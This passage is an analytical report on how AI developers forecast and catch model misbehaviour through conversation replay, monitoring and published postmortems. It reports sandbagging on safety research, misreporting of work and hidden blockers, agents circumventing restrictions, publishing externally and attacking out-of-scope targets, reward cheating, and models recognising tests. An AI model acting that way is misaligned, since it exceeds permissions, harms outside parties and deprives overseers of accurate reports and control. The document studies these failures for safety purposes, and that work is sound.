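The no-change forecast uses monitoring data from the previous model as the prediction for the new one. For nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4's real rate was within a factor of 1.5 of GPT-5.2's, so a company that had measured GPT-5.2 in use would have had a roughly accurate forecast for those nine. To measure these rates, a company has to grade a random sample of ordinary conversations, not just complaints or stored failures.

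But the no-change forecast can't warn that a rate will change. It would have missed the tripling of lies about tools, and it predicts a rate of zero for any fault that no earlier model had. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

OpenAI reasonably regards large changes as the most important, but before a release, developers have only the simulation's predictions of which rates will change. In eight cases, replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate in four of these cases, and assuming no change would have been closer in the other four. (This count was calculated from the published rates, not reported in the study.) At this stage of replay's development,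 a large predicted change was therefore a reason to investigate but not much more.

A developer can combine the simulated rates with the old model's real rate. The simulation found harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were too low, by a similar factor. Adjusting GPT-5.2's real rate by the predicted change gives a forecast of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, for GPT-5.4. That is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the simulated rate of 36.5 was. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 also compares one simulation with another, to cancel errors that affect both.

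Monitoring data also goes out of date quickly. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Finding failures nobody was looking for

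Replay would be most valuable if it revealed new kinds of failure, which a regression suite can't do. Calculator hacking is the only example so far. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using older conversations, their automated audit flagged calculator hacking. OpenAI could have found the problem before any user did, without anyone writing a test for it. But the researchers call the result limited evidence. It involves one fairly common fault, which they already knew about when they ran the audit.

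The researchers also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To estimate how rare a fault they could detect, they assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A fault in 0.003% of replies, or about one in 35,000, should appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. They set this chance low enough that, even with ten different new faults of that frequency, the probability of missing any would be at most 5%.

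In a service with ten million replies a day, a fault just below that threshold would occur almost 300 times a day. The assumption about ten sightings could be wrong, because nobody tested the audit by planting known faults in the data. OpenAI gives a different limit elsewhere, saying that replay in these experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would appear only three or four times in 700,000 replies. That may be enough to estimate the rate of something the graders already look for, but not to recognise a new pattern.

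The researchers suggest accounting for failures too rare to appear in the sample by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues corrected for their unsafe models. They add that even this would fail if a new model had abilities that the old conversations gave it no reason to use.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI's researchers measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and had it classify each as real use or a test. They also used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders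 or overseers will judge an answer instead of about the task itself.

| | Judged to be a test | Says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

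The copy of GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look real to GPT-5.2. The researchers didn't include Challenging Prompts in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether replayed conversations look more real than stored failures. Those prompts also come from real conversations, and OpenAI says tests drawn from production don't have this problem. A regression test that keeps the original conversation should look just as real, but it may look less real if engineers cut a long, untidy exchange down to one neat question.

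A developer can also create the problem by using tests repeatedly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied a stage of training that made its earlier model o3 better at difficult tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The post warns that if a company turns misbehaviour caught in real use into tests and then improves its models against them, it may keep selecting for models that behave well only when they expect monitoring. Such a model would pass the stored tests and misbehave instead when it thinks nobody is watching.

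OpenAI has been interested in using production conversations as tests since at least December 2025, when Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed them in a post on its alignment blog as a way around evaluation awareness. The 2026 study uses slightly refined versions of that post's categories of misaligned behaviour. By the March post on metagaming, OpenAI had become much more cautious about overfitting, where a model improves on the tests without improving elsewhere, but it still considered such tests worth running.

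### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. As with the shop's refund assistant, its environment may have changed by the time of a replay, and running the tools live could do real damage.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees, using GPT-5.4's past work to simulate the arrival of GPT-5.5. The model playing the tools could look at four things:

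- the original conversation, so that the same command could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- network services, in a form that let it read but not change anything

To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers gave another model two versions of the end of a task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four kinds of help and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

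A simulation can look convincing and still give the wrong failure rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks. They got rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, but they used only tasks for which they could restore the complete state of the code. Work that depends on a customer's private database, or on a web page that has since changed, would be harder to reproduce.

### Public conversations as a substitute

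Outsiders can't repeat the main study because OpenAI's conversations are private, so the researchers tested whether they could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Forecasts for three GPT-5 models based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

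*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at about the same rate as in real use, although no model had behaved that way when people had those conversations. So old requests can reveal a new fault in a new model, if the requests are ordinary and varied enough.

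But the forecasts were rough, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, though it roughly tripled for cases where a model concealed its uncertainty. That makes sense, because a grader can hardly tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

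Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for putting models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour. Another explanation they offer is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, but a second judge, also from OpenAI, produced nearly the same ranking.

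Sheahan helped lead the main study and Carroll was its corresponding author, so this wasn't an independent replication, and none appears to have been published. Another company could run the comparison with its own models, stored failures and users. For now, the replay figures describe only one company's chatbot, with models that followed each other within seven months.

### Use in later releases

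OpenAI still uses the method and made forecasts with it for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. Forecasts are a useful check on a developer only if somebody scores them, and OpenAI says it will make scoring them a priority for future system cards.

OpenAI simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations. The simulation predicted about as much harmful content overall as GPT-5.5 produced, but 40% more disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the model still met its standard. The simulation also showed no calculator hacking, but that result needed checking in real use because of the earlier false reassurance about GPT-5.4. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations did suggest that the simulation had become more accurate, with a median error of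 a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI also simulated its own staff using GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent. The simulation predicted more actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff used the model, monitoring found increases of similar size. This match is a good sign for tool simulation, but the simulation wasn't purely a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

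In September 2026, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also kept its older methods, and the same system card reports scores on Challenging Prompts and describes regression tests for jailbreaks that testers had found earlier.

Stored failures are still worth keeping because they can help a developer repair a model, even if they predict its failure rates badly. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved, and writes that it turned the observed failures into tests. It says that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

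## Published reports of failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's forecasts covered average rates of misbehaviour, which don't explain how a particular fault gets past a company's checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several of their own failures, describing what they had tested, what they had missed and who noticed each fault.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours.

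OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem, and until Tuesday to remove the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failure, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but gave no estimate of how many had talked to the faulty version. If OpenAI had held the release at 5% of users for those three days, not many more than 25 million people could have been exposed. But OpenAI would also have received fewer complaints, and it had already tried the model on a small group without recognising the problem.

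Before the release, the offline evaluations looked good and A/B test participants seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking more of its tone and style than of flattery. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's written rules for its models explicitly discourage it. OpenAI researchers were also already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work hadn't become part of the release process.

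OpenAI could have written a test for flattery before release, so this failure is weak evidence that developers have to release a model to learn how it misbehaves. It is better evidence that developers learn from real use how much a fault matters. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and flattery does more damage there than in a request for a recipe.

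The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI then judged the new model partly by the same kind of ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, such a reward encourages the model to flatter, and the flattery then improves its test results. OpenAI's early explanation was that the new reward, changes to memory and fresher data had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

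OpenAI now says it was wrong to launch the update despite its testers' doubts, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Suppose testers feel uneasy about ten of every 50 updates, and only one of those ten turns out badly. Blocking all ten would stop nine good updates to prevent one bad one. With 500 million users that might still be worthwhile, but a company could lose fewer good updates by testing whether the doubts are justified. OpenAI could have had the old and new versions answer the same few hundred personal questions and counted how often each simply agreed with the user.

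After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. By June 2026, Williams and colleagues were tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including the related problem of encouraging emotional dependence. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed mental health among its safety evaluations. It ran these evaluations at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there, and for the first time included tests specifically for users under 18. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra describes mental-health tests in which OpenAI simulates adversarial users. This format suits tests for emotional reliance, which can build up over many messages and is hard to capture in a single stored prompt.

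The existence of these tests doesn't show that later models flatter people less. A perfect score on a sycophancy test could be misleading, as GPT-5.4's perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing was. Stronger evidence would come from using the same grader to measure how often each model since 2025 flattered people in a random sample of real conversations.

### Claude, August and September 2025

A model's output can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and servers that run Claude. A team that reran its regression suite only after retraining would have had no reason to run it when these faults appeared.

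The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for conversations of up to a million tokens (words or word fragments). From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake, and the answers got worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests are spread across servers (load balancing), which unintentionally misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

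About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even the initial rate of 0.8% could affect many users, because programming tools make a lot of requests. If requests were misrouted independently at that rate, someone who made 45 of them would have a 30% chance of being affected. But they weren't independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some people had repeated trouble while others had none.

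The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A regression test works well here because a short program can look for the characters without a judge model.

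The third fault dated back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers discovered that the software that picks Claude's next token sometimes dropped the most probable one when randomness was set to zero. They added a workaround. Later they traced the problem to steps in the calculation that used different numerical precision, some 16-bit and others 32-bit, which could produce different results for which token was most probable.

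On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed users to a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

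A regression test for the arithmetic mismatch could have passed after the rewrite, because the mismatch was gone. Exposing the deeper fault would have required a test for the original symptom, a missing top token, across many batch sizes and configurations with the workaround switched off. Engineers who turn a failure into a test should therefore check for the symptom as well as the suspected cause. Removing the workaround in a separate release would also have helped, much as GitHub's engineers changed one major thing at a time.

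The approximate method was hard to debug because the same prompt could work once and then fail, and the fault could disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that matched the fault. Its engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there anyway. They then switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

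Anthropic ran the usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, along with spot checks by engineers and small canary releases. The evaluations didn't reveal the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The initial misrouting would also have been too small for most benchmarks to detect. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone can move its score by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by less than one point, even if every one of those answers were wrong. An evaluation on a separate test server can't detect misrouting, however many questions it contains, because it bypasses the router that handles users' requests.

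Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase to that day's change to load balancing.

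Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, run quality tests continuously on its production systems, and build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

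On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had made Claude Code slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff, but users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, it went back to the higher default.

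In this case the evaluations had detected the loss of quality. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, which a test of programming ability can't measure. OpenAI had made nearly the opposite mistake with GPT-4o, when it trusted users' approval over its experts' doubts. A developer needs to find out separately whether a change makes answers worse and whether users would accept the trade-off.

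On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude could continue working, but it forgot why it had made its earlier choices and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the program could no longer reuse stored text.

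The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal experiment. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

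A regression test for this bug would be simple to write. It would start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send several messages and check that the program still had the reasoning from after the break. But to write that test in advance, an engineer would have had to think of combining an idle session with several later messages.

Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. With the surrounding code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that newer models could catch some faults before release, but the evidence is a single bug that Anthropic already knew about. It also doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would raise false alarms, and engineers would soon ignore a reviewer that raised many.

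The last change, on 16 April, added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to keep most final answers under about 100 words and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

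A drop of that size is expensive to detect. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, a team needs about 2,900 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. At the $5–15 per run that Bhardwaj assumes for complex agents, the comparison would cost $29,000–87,000. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. A broad set of evaluations also produces more false alarms, though chance is a less likely explanation here because both models' scores dropped. The instruction was also easy to withdraw, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence before acting.

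### Whether the first Claude episode helped with the second

If Anthropic had learned general lessons in 2025, it should have found the faults of 2026 sooner. The dates show no clear improvement:

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September, depending on the platform | 30–44 |
| Unexpected characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
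| Missing tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–17 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Six faults are too few to show a trend, and they weren't equally hard to find. The change on 4 March was also deliberate, so most of its 34 days were spent deciding whether to reverse it.

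In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to find three faults in the systems that run its models. In 2026, it immediately confirmed that those systems were working properly, which is one sign of progress. The tests Anthropic promised in 2025 may explain the improvement, although the company doesn't credit them.

The new faults arose in the default settings, the handling of old reasoning and the system prompt. A test that compares a working server with a broken one wouldn't detect any of them, since the servers were correctly running the instructions that the product sent. Tests built from past failures can be expected to have this limit. They may well have protected the part of the system that failed in 2025, but they didn't cover the product around it.

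Some of the problems of 2025 returned in 2026. Users noticed first on both occasions, and Anthropic again found their early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. In 2026, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems users reported. Anthropic could have run the broader evaluations that later exposed the harmful instruction before the release, so it had not yet applied the more sensitive testing it had promised to changes in Claude Code's prompt.

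Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes that prompt. It also said that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code instead of a test version, and that changes that might reduce intelligence will get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. The broad evaluations directly address the length limits. Having staff use the public version might not have exposed the deleted reasoning, because the display change mostly hid that bug in the public version too. Catching it would also require people to leave sessions idle, return to them, and notice that Claude had forgotten something.

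Anthropic also did not publish how many people were affected in 2026, so the two episodes can't be compared on that measure. It reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April as compensation.

### OpenAI's long-running model, 2026

OpenAI found its next failures in a model used inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which disproved a geometrical conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI designed it to work unsupervised for very long periods, and at first let only a limited number of employees use it, with monitoring.

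OpenAI had tested the model before giving it to staff, but those evaluations didn't capture how it then behaved when it ran into a restriction. Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction. In some cases, each action looked acceptable on its own, but the sequence led to something the user would not have approved. A monitor that judges actions one by one can miss such a sequence.

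The model once published results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only within the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several outsiders had already used the results in their own work. The harm was slight, since the results were a better way to train a small language model. Still, the incident shows that a model available only to employees can affect people outside the company if it can reach the internet.

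OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, because the models had become worse at this as tasks went on. A new monitor examined whole tasks, and could pause them and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

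OpenAI credits the tests with making the model safer in production, but it published no before-and-after failure rates. It also changed the model, the monitoring and the users' controls in the same period, so the monitor could have prevented harm even if the model was no better. To measure what the tests contributed, OpenAI could run the old and new versions on unfamiliar long tasks in a closed environment, with the monitor recording but not intervening.

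A later example shows why unfamiliar tasks matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI used what it learned to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in none.

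The UK government's AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks before the model's public release, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. The model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did this, though the institute gave it fewer tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after instructions made clear that only listed targets were in scope.

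These results are compatible because the tasks were different. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it acknowledged that the models may have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. Still, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on a test built from one incident and did worse than its predecessor on another test of the same general fault, which is evidence that fixing a stored failure doesn't necessarily fix its whole class. Chen and colleagues had better results with small models when they worked on several varied benchmarks at once.

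Complaints also preceded tests in another case involving GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, people began to report in late August 2026 that the model was quietly doing poor work on AI safety research by overcomplicating simple tasks, giving up on approaches that worked and citing obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then designed tests for this behavior. The model completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist on safety work, compared with 16% on work to assess basic capabilities. This gap supports the complaints only if the two sets of tasks were equally hard.

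OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage. It suspected that training had accidentally rewarded the model for avoiding sensitive subjects without openly refusing, and it found a grader that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. A regression suite that used this grader would have rewarded hidden refusals instead of catching them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that OpenAI stopped

Tests before release can also catch failures. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Wall Street Journal's account that in September OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this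 could be unsafe.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at finishing difficult work, with less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing a task. A test suite that measured only completed tasks would have recorded an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

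Researchers at OpenAI noticed the fault before any customer encountered it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says only that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The news report it relies on didn't identify them, so it's unclear whether they included the tests that OpenAI had built from its earlier incidents. Those tests also dealt with agents exceeding their permission and could have caught the fault. If they did, this would be the practice at its best, with one model's failures preventing the release of another.

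Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use further training to reward the right behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Users therefore waited some weeks for a better model, which is a minor drawback if the fault in GPT-6.1 was serious.

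The new version had a related weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol both left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra when describing their work. For instance, an agent might report that its code was finished without mentioning that it couldn't run a test. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. Both models also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse.

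On most other alignment tests, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is not fully reassured by this because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so it may behave worse in use than its scores suggest. His suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and replaying conversations or monitoring real work would test it better than more artificial tests.

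OpenAI stopped one model partly because it gave misleading accounts of its work, and seven weeks later released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. The second fault may have been much milder. The news reports on GPT-6.1 include no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had improved the model enough or had accepted more risk.

OpenAI had released a model with a known regression before. Prior to GPT-5.6 Sol's release, the company found that in simulated coding work the model took actions users would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at about 1 in 400 tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had evaluated.

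OpenAI acknowledged the increase but considered the absolute rate low. At that rate, a company that gives the model 10,000 coding tasks a day would have about 25 such incidents daily. Whether this is tolerable depends on how many the company can undo. The tests found the fault in time, and the decision then depended on how much harm OpenAI was willing to accept.

### Which failures become public

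Nearly all the details of these cases come from the companies that made the mistakes. They chose which dates, numbers and causes to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations or the code. For example, Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand. The faults it describes plausibly explain the complaints of 2025, but only Anthropic has the records that could rule out other explanations.

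OpenAI and Anthropic also report failures more readily when users have noticed them. Many people had already noticed the problems with GPT-4o and Claude, so the companies had a strong reason to explain them. They have no such reason when a model gives slightly wrong tax advice and nobody complains. Public reports therefore overrepresent faults that users can recognise, and these are the faults for which learning from production works best.

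Companies may not publish the failures they find internally. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, when it adopted a new system for reporting misaligned behaviour. OpenAI admitted that it had been publishing such cases less often than it wanted to. More reports in the following months could therefore reflect more openness, more failures or both.

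Faults that a developer catches before release leave even less of a public record. When a candidate model fails a test, engineers usually retrain it, and customers never learn that the failed version existed. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because it had a name and a planned release date. An unnamed candidate that failed the same tests earlier would probably have attracted no attention.

This makes it impossible to calculate from the reports how well either company's testing works. Suppose two developers each prepare 20 updates with serious faults. The first catches 18 before release, and users notice the other two. The second catches two, and users notice two of the 18 it releases. Each developer publishes two reports about faults its tests missed, so their public records look the same, although the first caught 90% of its faulty updates and the second caught 10%.

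A developer could provide the missing numbers by listing every serious fault it finds in a candidate or released model, with the date and detection method. The list would still leave out faults that nobody noticed. To estimate how many there are, the developer could plant known faults in test versions, such as misrouting 1% of requests or adding a harmful line to a system prompt, and have staff who don't know about them run the normal release checks. Anthropic's tests for distinguishing working software from broken software are a step toward this. If the checks caught only three of ten planted faults, the developer would know that its release process was weak before a user discovered it.

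## What monitoring of live AI systems finds, misses and finds late

Nobody knows how many faults a live AI system has, unlike a test version in which staff have planted a known number. The developer has to piece together what is going wrong from complaints, automatic checks, outside research and news reports. Rao and colleagues compiled the difficulties of this work from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. How people interact with AI systems came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Some of the harms that are hardest to monitor involve these interactions.

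### Ratings and complaints

A chatbot's users read far more of its replies than its developer can, but few report the bad ones. Anthropic also found it hard to tell early complaints about Claude from normal variation. Sorting complaints by symptom can help. If a service gets about 1,000 complaints a day, and the number normally varies by 50 or so, nobody will notice a fault that adds 40. But if only two a day usually mention foreign characters in English answers, 40 more will stand out. This works for symptoms that users can name, but a complaint that the model "feels less intelligent" could have many causes.

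Ratings can mislead when people like something that harms them, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants to stop taking a medicine will probably give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees.

Users of agents may not see the failure, because they read a summary at the end of a task rather than the hundreds of actions behind it. The summary may leave out what went wrong, as GPT-6.2's summaries sometimes did.

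### Automatic graders on live traffic

A grader that reads a sample of conversations can catch failures that no user reports, but only the kinds its developer told it to look for. It may also miss many of those, as judge models did in the earlier experiments on code and medical advice.

Measuring recall on live traffic is harder than in an experiment, because nobody knows how many failures the traffic contains. If a grader flags 500 of a million conversations and reviewers confirm 400 as failures, the developer knows that one alarm in five is false, but not how many failures the grader missed. To find out, reviewers have to read conversations it didn't flag. If they read 10,000 of these at random and find two failures, the grader has probably missed about 200 in the million, and its recall is about 67%. Because this estimate is based on only two failures, its 95% confidence interval is wide,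 from about 24 missed failures to about 720, which corresponds to a recall between 36% and 94%.

Published counts of what a company has caught are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that figures such as Anthropic's count of banned accounts partly reflect how much a company invests in detection. If misuse falls by a quarter while the share the company detects doubles, the number of cases it reports rises by half.

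### Analysing conversations without reading them

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how a company could review its logs without invading its users' privacy. One approach, used by Anthropic's Clio, is to have a model summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff see a description of each group instead of what individuals wrote. Rao and colleagues report that Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and warn that patterns found in one AI system may not hold in another.

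The trade-off matters most for rare failures. A tool that protects individuals' privacy has to hide very small groups of conversations, since a group of three could identify someone. If it analyses a million conversations and hides any group smaller than 500, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear in about 100 of them and stay hidden, unless the tool puts them in a larger group.

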